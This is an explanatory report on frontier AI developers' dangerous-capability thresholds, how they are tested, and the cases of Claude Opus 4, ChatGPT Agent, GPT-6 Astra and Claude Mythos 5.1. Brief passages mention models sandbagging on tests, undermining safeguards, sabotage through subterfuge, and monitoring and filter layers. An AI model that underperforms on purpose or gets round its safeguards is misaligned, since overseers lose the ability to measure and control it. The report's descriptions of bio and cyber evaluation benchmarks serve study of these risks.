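# Whether frontier AI models have begun crossing dangerous-capability thresholds

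## What dangerous-capability thresholds are

A capability threshold is a level of ability, described in advance in an AI developer's policy, at which a model could contribute to severe harm and needs stronger safeguards. One example is the ability to help a person with an ordinary science degree make a known biological weapon. The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, began writing these thresholds down in 2023, when they thought models were still some way from reaching them.

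In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) stated that the company's most advanced models, even without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. A month later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards required at its biological-weapons threshold, because it could not show that the model was below that threshold. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the highest cybersecurity level in its framework. In November, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automating AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic bases that finding on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it has observed from current models.

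If frontier models have reached levels that their makers marked as dangerous in advance, the harm they could do today depends on how well the safeguards hold, who gets access, and what those people (or the models themselves) try to do. But the companies might be wrong about their models, or might have set the levels lower than the word "dangerous" suggests. Judging either possibility requires knowing what the companies wrote down.

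### From a route to harm to a safeguard

A developer starts with a threat model, which describes who could cause severe harm by a particular route, what stands in their way today, and which obstacles an AI model could remove. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks an area of capability only if the route to harm is plausible, the ability is measurable, and the harm would be severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Harm counts as new if nobody could have caused it in that way with the tools of about 2021. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement meet these criteria, but help with nuclear weapons currently does not, so OpenAI only researches it.

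A system of thresholds catches only the dangers that somebody has thought to describe. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a review on the forum LessWrong, criticizes OpenAI's 2025 revision of its framework for dropping an explicit category for "unknown unknowns". According to the review, OpenAI now handles unforeseen dangers by revising the framework once they become known.

Next the developer names the ability that would open the route. For known biological weapons, OpenAI specifies "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice. This is usually called uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with a model than with the other means they have, such as the internet. A model that recites correct facts about pathogens gives little uplift if a search engine supplies the same facts just as fast. Uplift therefore depends on the baseline. OpenAI compares its models with the tools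 available in 2021. For new biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. So a model can be over a threshold while adding nothing to what last year's models offered.

Then the developer tests its models for the ability. OpenAI runs automated tests that can keep up with frequent releases, and occasionally runs slower, deeper studies to check that the automated tests still measure what they should. Ordinary models refuse many dangerous requests, which hides whether they could have complied, so testers often use a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training. A model might also do worse on a test than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. If OpenAI cannot get around that, it plans to assume a conservative upper bound on the model's true score. An internal Safety Advisory Group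 reads the results and recommends what to do, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The public mostly learns of the outcome from the system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards that the developer publishes with the model.

Crossing the threshold brings stronger safeguards, meaning measures that limit harm from a capable model, such as refusals, misuse filters, restricted access, monitoring and protection against theft. Theft matters because a trained model is in the end a very large file of numbers, its weights, and whoever copies the file can run the model without the filters. Anthropic (2026) gives a fairly concrete picture on the web page where it keeps the history of its policy. The design it planned in October 2024 had four layers:

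- access controls, which fit the safeguards to the kind of user and let vetted partners work with looser ones;
- classifiers, which are separate AI models that read requests and answers as they appear and can step in before an answer is complete;
- slower monitoring, in which a cheap model scans conversations and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one;
- a rapid response to jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions.

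To protect the weights, Anthropic planned to require several people's approval for access, and to plant fake weights as bait for intruders.

At OpenAI's lower level, High, the company must have protections against misuse in place before it releases a model. At the upper level, Critical, it needs safeguards while the model is still in development, whether or not it plans a release, because such a model could do damage from inside the company. The 2025 framework does not list safeguards for Critical, but it requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified some.

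### Anthropic's safety levels and the change of February 2026

The idea came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document that maps the company's practices to new laws. Anthropic was the first company to adopt it, with its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have since published similar policies. GovAI also says these voluntary policies served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

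Anthropic organised its first policy around AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, a name that echoes laboratory biosafety levels. At first an ASL described both a class of model and its safeguards, but since October 2024 Anthropic has used the term for the safeguards alone. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, Anthropic could deploy a model with ASL-2 safeguards if its capabilities were far enough below the thresholds. If a model had passed a threshold, Anthropic could deploy it only after putting the stricter ASL-3 safeguards in place and checking that the model did not need more.

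More importantly, the October 2024 revision required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold, where it had previously relied on tests specified in advance. This puts the burden of proof on the claim of safety, which becomes harder to prove as models improve, even if none has crossed a threshold. By 10 February 2026, Anthropic had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

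Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which no longer sets a fixed list of controls for each future capability level because Anthropic had come to find such lists too rigid. Anthropic now holds that a developer whose model passes a given threshold should make a strong argument that catastrophic harm will not follow, and describes only roughly what that argument is likely to need. It still uses "ASL-3" as a name for protections it already has in place.

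The rewrite also changed what Anthropic promises. Under the older policy, it committed to bringing the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. The new policy has a table that lists, for each threshold, what Anthropic plans to do as a company and what the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk low. Anthropic says that on its own it "cannot commit to following" the industry column. It cites a collective action problem, in which a careful developer that pauses while others continue lets the least careful ones set the pace and loses its place at the frontier of safety research. Anthropic still makes a narrower promise to delay development as needed if it has, or is about to have, a model past its threshold for automated research and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay would last until it can make the strong argument,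 or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

This makes compliance harder to verify. An outsider with enough access can check whether a listed control exists, but the strength of an argument is a matter of judgment, and Anthropic concedes in the policy that developers may judge it very differently. GovAI thought it better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow in practice, but left open whether the change would do good overall.

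Anthropic introduced risk reports to present these arguments. A risk report comes out every three to six months and covers all of the company's public models and some internal ones, whereas a system card accompanies the release of one model. Each risk report must include a judgment of the overall level of risk and whether the benefits justify it. For example, the contents page of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists eight numbered claims in the part on misaligned AI (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend), including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, followed by the ways the argument could fail. An outside reviewer must examine a report if it covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out a lot.

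### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, with four levels of risk: Low, Medium, High and Critical. Version 2, from April 2025, has only High and Critical. This change arguably removed little, as the LessWrong review acknowledges, because every model is at least Low and neither Low nor Medium had much practical effect. OpenAI defines High as a capability that significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and Critical as one that opens a qualitatively new route "with no ready precedent".

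Version 2 also lists research categories, which are abilities that worry OpenAI but that it cannot yet measure well or that do harm only in combination with others. They include sandbagging, long unsupervised operation, self-replication and undermining safeguards. None of these has a threshold, but they can still change what OpenAI has to do. If a model is High or Critical in a tracked area and is also found to be capable of undermining its safeguards, the company has to show that the safeguards would hold anyway.

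OpenAI plans to replace this framework, at least in its present form. In August 2026, shortly before it placed Astra at Critical, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Most of the framework dates from 2023, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had to define the Critical level before any model came near it, and learned only in 2026 how the definition fitted a real model.

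Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. It calls its thresholds critical capability levels, but "critical" here does not correspond to OpenAI's upper level. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the cyber threshold from version 3.0 of the framework. A model reaches it by giving enough uplift with high-impact cyberattacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. The definition does not specify how much uplift is enough, or for whom. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, governments set the goal of defining the point at which risks from frontier AI become severe, but Jackson and colleagues find that nobody has yet published a set of thresholds that everyone accepts.

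### Early and later thresholds

The table below compares the three companies' thresholds in plain words. The Anthropic entries follow version 3.4 of its policy, from July 2026. The table includes only Google DeepMind's cybersecurity level, though the company has levels in other areas too. CB-1 and CB-2 are Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about and haven't fixed.

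| Area | Company and threshold | What the model can do | Early or later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | Anthropic, CB-1 | Help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons | Early |
| Biology | OpenAI, High | Help novices create known biological or chemical threats | Early |
| Biology | Anthropic, CB-2 | Stand in for the rare experts whom new weapons require | Later |
| Biology | OpenAI, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a biological threat with no human involved | Later |
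| Cyber | OpenAI, High | Automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Early |
| Cyber | Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add to severe harm | Early |
| Cyber | OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit zero-days in many well-defended critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack, alone | Later |
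| Cyber | Anthropic | No threshold | |
| AI research | OpenAI, High | Help each OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would | Early |
| AI research | OpenAI, Critical | Do AI research fully on its own, or cut the time for a generation of progress to a fifth | Later |
| AI research | Anthropic, automated R&D | Replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers, or double the pace of AI progress | Later |
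| Sabotage | Anthropic, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Early |
| Sabotage | OpenAI | No threshold, only research categories | |

Thresholds can be divided into early and later ones, though the companies do not sort them this way. At an early threshold, a model makes a known kind of harm easier to cause or possible for more people. For example, a novice might get further, or a routine attack might take fewer people. At a later threshold, the model replaces something that has so far been scarce for everybody, such as a world-class weapons scientist or a whole research staff. Early thresholds also give companies time to prepare. OpenAI has a High level in AI research because the security and safety work it will need at the Critical level takes a long time, and it wants much of that work done by the time the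 first signs of acceleration appear.

Anthropic's sabotage threshold is unusual because it depends partly on how a model is used. A model reaches it with only "moderate" capacity for acting on its own and for subterfuge, if people rely on it heavily and give it access to sensitive systems. Anthropic therefore uses the column heading "capability or usage threshold". A company could cross this threshold by giving an existing model more of its internal work, without training a new one.

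Anthropic's cybersecurity row is blank because none of the four rows in its current policy covers cyber. Version 2.2 of the policy described a worrying level of cyber ability, including the discovery of chains of zero-days, and Jackson and colleagues list it among the industry's thresholds, though with no risk level attached. A model could therefore meet OpenAI's highest cyber level but have no cyber threshold to cross under Anthropic's current policy.

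Of these definitions, the one for automated research has changed the most. In 2023 Anthropic had a threshold for models that could survive and copy themselves without human help. A year later it decided that this ability, at the level first considered, did not call for ASL-3, and made it a checkpoint that prompts more testing. It added a threshold for AI research instead. In March 2025 it split that threshold into two levels, one for a model that can do the work of an entry-level researcher and one for a model that dramatically speeds up progress. Version 3.0 kept a single, high threshold for a model that could compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic clarified that wording in April 2026 and revised it again in July, adding that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

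The July revision made the threshold somewhat harder to meet, because Anthropic ruled that it would not count a case in which AI assistance merely offsets a slowdown from other causes. Anthropic says it wants to capture the onset of AI progress that feeds on itself, rather than a steady pace. The distinction is reasonable, and the company logs every change in public. It also declared the threshold met four months later, which is evidence against the suspicion that it makes revisions like these to avoid meeting a threshold as its models get close.

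Even this later threshold is deliberately set well short of catastrophe. METR calls it an "early warning threshold" in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July 2026, but agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

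## What it means to say a model has crossed a threshold

METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold for automated research, which is a weaker claim than saying they had. Companies use similar hedges when they announce new models, and news reports often drop them. In July 2025, OpenAI applied the safeguards for its High level in biology to ChatGPT Agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user, but said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk* reported that testing had shown the model could help non-experts carry out harmful actions. By December, the hedge was missing from Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, which said that ChatGPT Agent "did indeed rate 'high'".

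Any of four statements can lie behind a report like these:

| Statement | Evidence it needs | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model passed a test's indicative threshold | A score at or above a level that the developer fixed in advance | Experts review the result, and may order deeper study |
| The developer cannot rule out a crossing | An attempt to show that the model is below the threshold, which did not succeed | Work on safeguards begins, and some policies make the safeguards compulsory |
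| The developer treats the model as having crossed | None beyond the developer's decision | The threshold's safeguards apply, and later tests may lift them |
| The model has crossed | Positive evidence of the ability that the threshold describes | The safeguards apply, and the developer can no longer argue that the model is safe because it lacks the ability |

An indicative threshold is a score on a particular test that a developer takes as a sign, but not proof, that a model may be near or past a capability threshold. OpenAI sets these scores for its automated tests, and wants the tests to have high precision (few false alarms) and high recall (few misses). Its Safety Advisory Group can then decide whether the model has crossed the capability threshold, or ask for slower work such as laboratory studies. The group considers how sound the tests were as well as the scores.

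To rule out a crossing, a developer has to show with enough confidence that a model is below the threshold. Anthropic's policy in force in May 2025 required the company to map the likely routes to harm and run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. Researchers with the resources of a realistic attacker had to try, and fail, to get useful results from a version without safety training. Anthropic also had to forecast whether better techniques would change the conclusion before the next round of tests.

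A developer may be unable to rule out that a model has crossed a threshold because the model is strong, but also because the tests are too blunt to settle the matter. "We cannot rule it out" is therefore as much a statement about the developer's evidence as about the model. In a footnote to its policy, Anthropic warns of "a substantial period" in which models are not demonstrably close to a threshold but the company still cannot rule out the risk to its satisfaction.

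Treating a model as having crossed a threshold is a decision rather than a finding. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, if the company could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would automatically "act as though the model has surpassed" it. A company can also make this decision early, as a precaution, before any test result calls for it.

How hard it is to show that a model has crossed a threshold depends on how the threshold is defined. If it concerns finding and exploiting unknown software flaws, a working attack on such a flaw is direct evidence. The early biology thresholds concern what people with modest training could do with a model that they could not do otherwise. Nobody can test this fully, because a complete test would mean producing a weapon. Developers have to infer the answer from quizzes, partial tasks and expert opinion, which is probably why they so often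 say only that a model is being "treated as" having crossed a biology threshold.

### Why an easy test can rule out but not rule in

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its new model is over some threshold. It runs a fairly easy test, which 95% of models over the threshold would pass, but so would 60% of models under it. All of these numbers are invented. For 1,000 models in the same position, the results would look like this:

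| | Pass | Fail | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over the threshold | 285 | 15 | 300 |
| Under the threshold | 420 | 280 | 700 |
| All models | 705 | 295 | 1,000 |
| Share over the threshold | 40% | 5% | 30% |

A pass raises the chance that a model is over the threshold from 30% to only about 40%, because models over the threshold pass only about 1.6 times as often as models under it. A fail is stronger evidence and lowers the chance to about 5%, because models under the threshold fail eight times as often as models over it.

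A pass on a hard test is stronger evidence than a fail. If 60% of models over the threshold pass and only 5% of those below it do, a pass raises the developer's estimate of the probability that its model has crossed from 30% to about 84%, while a fail lowers it to about 15%. Supporting the claim that a model has crossed would require a hard test of this kind.

Adding more easy tests provides limited evidence. Three passes would raise the chance to about 63% if the tests were independent, but three tests of virology knowledge are not. A single pass also does little to settle a disagreement. It would move someone who starts at 10% to about 15%, and someone who starts at 60% to about 70%.

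Real tests can be even less informative than the invented one. On a set of virology questions that OpenAI used for ChatGPT Agent, every model it compared beat the average human score, including the much older GPT-4o. When every model passes, a pass means almost nothing, and the test can no longer clear any model of having the dangerous capability. This is roughly how developers came to say "we cannot rule it out" so often. Earlier models were cleared because they failed easy tests, but newer models passed them, which left developers with something like the 40% in the table.

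### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent

The decision on Claude Opus 4 began with the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), that model was far enough below the company's threshold for weapons help (then called CBRN-3, a forerunner of CB-1) to be released with ordinary safeguards. But it had improved on some weapons-related tasks, and Anthropic expected later models to approach or cross the threshold. The company therefore decided to apply the stricter ASL-3 protections to its next most advanced model, even if it had not yet determined that the model needed them. It wanted to have the protections ready early and to get practice running them, since it expected to have to refine them.

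Opus 4 then did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of these tasks, and some outside testers told Anthropic that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3. It was still trying to determine whether the model needed ASL-3 when it released it in May 2025, and explained that determining a model's status takes longer the closer the model is to a threshold.

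Anthropic's two justifications for the Opus 4 upgrade imply different things about the model. If Anthropic had to upgrade because it could not show that Opus 4 was below the threshold, the upgrade is some evidence about the test results. But in its public announcement, Anthropic describes the decision as proactive and points out that its policy allows it to use a higher standard than it is sure a model needs. An outsider could learn nothing about the model from an upgrade made for that reason. Probably both justifications were true. The best sign that the tests mattered is that in May 2025, when Anthropic could not rule out a crossing for Opus 4, it could still do so for Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model of the same generation. Sonnet 4 had improved too, but Anthropic found that it did not approach the threshold.

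Anthropic protected Opus 4 with more than 100 security controls and with filters that monitored conversations in real time, at first only for biological weapons. One of the controls limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them out under this limit and would be easier to catch. Anthropic also had to check whether the model needed the next level up, ASL-4, and determined that it did not. It left open the possibility of removing the ASL-3 protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

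Two months later, OpenAI took what it called a precautionary approach to ChatGPT Agent because of the trend across its models. In the system card, it explained that its previous models were already "on the cusp" of the High threshold in biology and that the new one was a little better. Each recent gain looked minor by itself, but OpenAI believed that such gains could together move a model across the threshold.

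This argument guards against a real mistake, since a developer that compares each model only with the last one and looks for a big jump may never notice a crossing that happens in small steps. But it doesn't show where in the series the threshold lies, and it would have worked about as well for the model before or the model after. ChatGPT Agent's official status changed, yet *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the model performed similarly to past models like o3 on OpenAI's dangerous-capability tests.

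The rest of the evidence was mixed. OpenAI invited experts to try a helpful-only version, and they thought it could greatly help people who already had laboratory experience, but that its mistakes could also set them back by months. In the same system card, OpenAI rated the model below High in cybersecurity, where it did about as well as o3. OpenAI therefore found that the model had not crossed one threshold and decided to treat it as having crossed another, and a headline about a "high-risk model" conveys neither. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it repeated the sentences about biology almost word for word.

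### Astra between August and September 2026

OpenAI's statements about Astra changed within four weeks. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that the model was at the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, from a few days of internal results and expert assessments, and it called the evaluations preliminary. On 1 September, it wrote that it now believed Astra "meets" the threshold. Two days later, it released Astra, and its *Safety overview* (2026) described the model as OpenAI's first to "reach" Critical.

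In between, OpenAI gathered new evidence that can support a positive finding. In expert-led assessments, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks, which a model below the threshold would seldom manage. Its perfect score on a public benchmark was weak evidence, since it might have seen the material in training. The finding still requires some judgment, because OpenAI's definition refers to "many" hardened systems and no tester can try them all.

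In May 2025, Anthropic could not determine whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed the company's threshold for known biological weapons. More than a year later, it still found the question hard to answer for much stronger models.

OpenAI put most of the internal safeguards in place before the finding. In August, it paused all work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It moved testing into isolated environments, added protection for the model's weights, and began monitoring Astra for risky actions wherever the model worked as an agent, including in training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise dates the stronger controls to when the company determined that Astra "might reach" Critical. The safeguards OpenAI added in September mainly concerned the release. At first, only a small group of testers would get access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities.

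OpenAI's framework allows the release of a model that meets Critical if safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. OpenAI judged that they did for Astra and released it broadly. Critical can be misread as ruling out release, since Axios's December 2025 article described it as the level "at which models are unsafe to be released publicly". The announcement that a model "meets Critical" is about what the model can do, so the decision to release it rests on a separate claim about how well the safeguards work.

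### The hard case of Claude Mythos 5.1

On the day OpenAI declared Astra Critical, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, to vetted users. Anthropic writes in the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for the two, "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities". Taken alone, this sentence states that the model has crossed the threshold for help with known weapons.

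Later in the same document, Anthropic is less definite about whether Mythos 5.1 crosses the CB-1 threshold. In its findings on chemical and biological risks, it writes that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the threshold, and that it has conservatively treated earlier models as if they did. In the automated tests, the model passed two kinds of virology task but not a third task, which involved evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. After these tests, Anthropic concludes that the model's capabilities "may cross" the threshold. In its conclusions, it applies "the same CB-1 designation" to Mythos 5.1 as to its predecessor, Mythos 5.

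They do not strictly contradict each other, because a company can judge that something is true without being fully confident of it. The summary does mention "some uncertainty", though it is unclear whether this concerns CB-1 or the finding, in the same sentence, that the model falls short of CB-2. But "conservatively" is an odd word to use for acting on what you believe. It suggests that Anthropic's best guess might be that the model is under the threshold, or that it has no settled guess, and a reader cannot tell whether the company puts the chance that the model has crossed it at 40% or 90%.

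The detailed argument supports only the weaker reading. Anthropic reasons that it treated earlier models as having CB-1 capabilities, and that Mythos 5.1 is generally more capable than they are. That is a good reason to give Mythos 5.1 the same safeguards, but it doesn't show that the model has crossed the threshold, because Anthropic treated the earlier models that way as a precaution, without establishing that any of them had crossed. *Behold Mythos!*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic also found it "difficult to say" whether Mythos 5 had crossed. Anthropic calls the new model's gains in this area modest, and the biology experts who had tried both models rated Mythos 5.1 as equal to Mythos 5 or lower.

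It is safest to say that Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having crossed CB-1 and leans, to an unknown degree, towards thinking that it has. The summary, which is the part most people will read, is worded more strongly than the evidence supports.

Anthropic says that once it has the right safeguards in place, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed the threshold. This is sensible for a company deciding what to do, because the answer would not change its decision. The answer matters more to people outside the company, such as a government trying to work out how many models in the world could help somebody make a weapon.

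### Acting before proof

The main argument for precaution is that leaving safeguards off a dangerous model would do more harm than putting them on a safe one. Fortune (2025) quotes Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who could not "say for sure" that ChatGPT Agent would enable a novice to cause severe biological harm, but thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without comprehensive safeguards. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological security, presents the decision to use those safeguards as an example for other developers to follow.

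Suppose in the worked example, again with invented numbers, that leaving a model over the threshold without safeguards is ten times as bad as putting safeguards on a model that does not need them. Safeguards are then the better bet whenever the chance of a crossing is above one in eleven, or about 9%. At 30% the developer should add them before running any test, and at 40% it should keep them. Only a fail, which lowers the chance to 5%, would justify leaving them off. This fits Anthropic's 2025 policy, under which the safeguards apply unless the company can show that they are unnecessary. It also means that easy tests are useful for exempting weak models from safeguards. If the ratio were a hundred to one, though, even a fail on this test would not justify leaving safeguards off.

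Filters and security controls take months to build and get right, so a developer that waits for proof that a model has crossed a threshold may have to choose between holding back a finished model and releasing it unprotected. OpenAI therefore starts work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before it has formally determined that the model has done so. It also treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release. In some areas the only conclusive proof would be a catastrophe, and OpenAI acknowledges in its framework that significant safeguards may be needed against harms that have never happened.

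Critics can reply that all this blurs what anybody knows. Journalists contribute to the blurring, but so does Barak. He was careful in the statement that Fortune quotes, but in a post reproduced in *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, he also called ChatGPT Agent the first model "we classified as 'High' capability for biorisk". "Classified as" and "treated as" may mean the same thing to people inside the company, since the same safeguards follow, but outsiders hear a finding and may take it as evidence about how dangerous AI has become.

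This is a good objection to how companies write but a weak one to the safeguards. A developer can act as though a model had crossed a threshold without asserting that it has. Anthropic did roughly this with CB-2, its threshold for replacing the rare experts needed to make new weapons. It determined that Mythos 5.1 does not cross CB-2 but still restricted the model's help with sensitive biology research because of its advanced abilities. Readers can tell both what Anthropic believes and what it did. The company could have written about CB-1 in the same way, ideally with a rough probability.

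A related worry is that the labels will stop being informative. By December 2025, OpenAI was planning "as though each new model" could reach High in cybersecurity, according to Axios. If every new model gets the label, it no longer distinguishes models that barely worry the company from those that worry it a great deal. So far this has happened more at the early thresholds than at the later ones. Anthropic still found Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, and OpenAI had assessed the models before Astra at High rather than Critical. But tests quickly become uninformative, and a company that applies a label whenever it is unsure will then apply it to more models, even if the models stay the same.

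Precaution also has drawbacks, which fall largely on legitimate users. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biology questions gets the user switched to an older, weaker model. Anthropic kept the same biological safeguards for Fable 5.1. It reports that the new model's cyber filters raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but still expects them to block some harmless work because it chose a wide safety margin. OpenAI warns that its checks on Astra can stop legitimate tasks, including defensive security work and some tasks with no obvious link to security. Special access for vetted biologists and security staff solves part of the problem, but it does little for those who have not yet been vetted. When safeguards delay people who are repairing software flaws, they also reduce safety.

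The consequences of a false alarm also depend on the level. At High, a needless safeguard means extra computing and some annoyed customers. At Critical, a false alarm could halt development, which would be very expensive. A chance of crossing that easily justifies full precaution at High might therefore not justify it at Critical. In August, OpenAI stopped only the work on Astra that fell short of the new controls, a compromise between full precaution and waiting for proof.

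If the safeguards will stay whatever the tests find, precaution can also give a developer less reason to pay for the slow studies that would show whether a model has really crossed a threshold. Expert time is limited, and as long as the safeguards hold, it is fair to spend it on the next threshold up, where the answer would still change a decision. But the LessWrong post on ChatGPT Agent observes that with this model, for the first time, OpenAI's case for safety rested on its safeguards rather than just on the model's lack of dangerous abilities. If somebody gets past the filters or steals the weights, how much harm they can do depends on whether the model had in fact crossed the threshold.

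## Biology: whether models help novices make known weapons

A model reaches CB-1, Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to "create/obtain and deploy" chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". A model reaches OpenAI's High level in biology if it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices "that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", so both thresholds concern help to someone closer to a biology graduate than to a random member of the public.

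Anthropic's CB-1 is stricter than OpenAI's threshold about the outcome, because it covers using the weapon as well as making it, and the weapon must be capable of causing a catastrophe. But it may be looser about how much the model has to help. OpenAI's wording requires the model to enable the novice to make the weapon, while Anthropic's requires significant help, which a model could arguably give to someone who still fails. Neither company quantifies "significantly" or "meaningful", which leaves a lot of room for disagreement because trials with people have found anything from no clear benefit to a fourfold one.

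Both thresholds also cover chemical weapons, but there is little published evidence on those. OpenAI concentrates on biology, where it thinks the potential harm is greater, and uses the results as indicators for both biology and chemistry. All three of Anthropic's automated tests for CB-1 concern viruses. Anthropic also asked three chemistry experts to try Claude Mythos 5.1. Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it 0 on a scale from 0 to 4.

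### The written tests and the scores

OpenAI's working hypothesis is that a lack of laboratory skill is one of a novice's main obstacles. Written protocols omit details that experienced people fill in with tacit knowledge, which they learned in the lab and never wrote down. Experienced people are also better at troubleshooting failed experiments. OpenAI gives models four written tests of these abilities and uses a human score on each test as an indicative threshold.

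Götting, Medeiros and colleagues introduced the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in 2025. The test comes from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. OpenAI uses 322 of its questions, all written by virologists. Each question presents a laboratory problem, sometimes with a picture, and four to ten statements about it. An answer earns credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Random guessing would be right about one time in sixteen on a question with four statements and about one time in a thousand on one with ten, so even low scores can reflect real knowledge. SecureBio recruited 36 expert virologists, who averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialties and were allowed to use the internet.

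ProtocolQA has 108 questions about common published procedures. The question writers put a serious error into each procedure and described the result, and the model must explain in a short answer how to fix the procedure. The human scores come from nineteen scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience.

TroubleshootingBench has a similar format but is harder to answer from memory. Scientists wrote out 52 procedures they had used themselves, in versions that are not available online, and made up three realistic mistakes for each. Twelve experts supplied the human scores.

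OpenAI built its tacit-knowledge test of 60 multiple-choice questions with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Some answers can be found only by knowing people in the field, and others only by having tried the procedure. The human baseline of 80% is the score from taking the experts' most common answer to each question, so it represents a panel of experts rather than a typical expert.

Anthropic also uses the VCT, along with two kinds of test without a human baseline. In two long virology tasks, a model working as an agent designs the entire complex process for acquiring a pathogen. Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable. A screening test measures whether the model can design DNA orders that would get past suppliers' safety checks and still yield a working virus. The model reaches the "low concern" mark if it meets five criteria for all ten pathogens in the test.

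The table gives the scores for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.1, both released in September 2026. The scores in brackets count every refusal as correct.

| Test | Model | Mark to beat | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VCT | Astra | 31%, about the 80th percentile of experts | 55.8% (63.1%) |
| VCT | Mythos 5.1 | 22.1%, the expert average | 58% |
| ProtocolQA | Astra | 54%, the 80th percentile of experts | 41.4% (45.4%) |
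| TroubleshootingBench | Astra | 36.4%, the 80th percentile of experts | 48.4% (63.5%) |
| Tacit knowledge | Astra | 80%, the experts' consensus | 63.3% (90.0%) |
| Long virology tasks | Mythos 5.1 | 0.80, set by Anthropic | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| DNA screening | Mythos 5.1 | All 10 pathogens | 1 of 10 |

OpenAI concludes that Astra is above the marks on three of the four tests. The result on one of the three, the tacit-knowledge test, depends on how OpenAI treats refusals. Astra got the equivalent of 38 of the 60 questions right and 6 wrong, and refused or sidestepped the other 16. OpenAI counts those 16 as correct, which gives an upper bound on what the model knows. If you leave them out, Astra got 38 of 44 right, or 86%. It needed only 10 of the 16 to reach the mark, so it probably knows enough to pass unless those questions were much harder than the rest.

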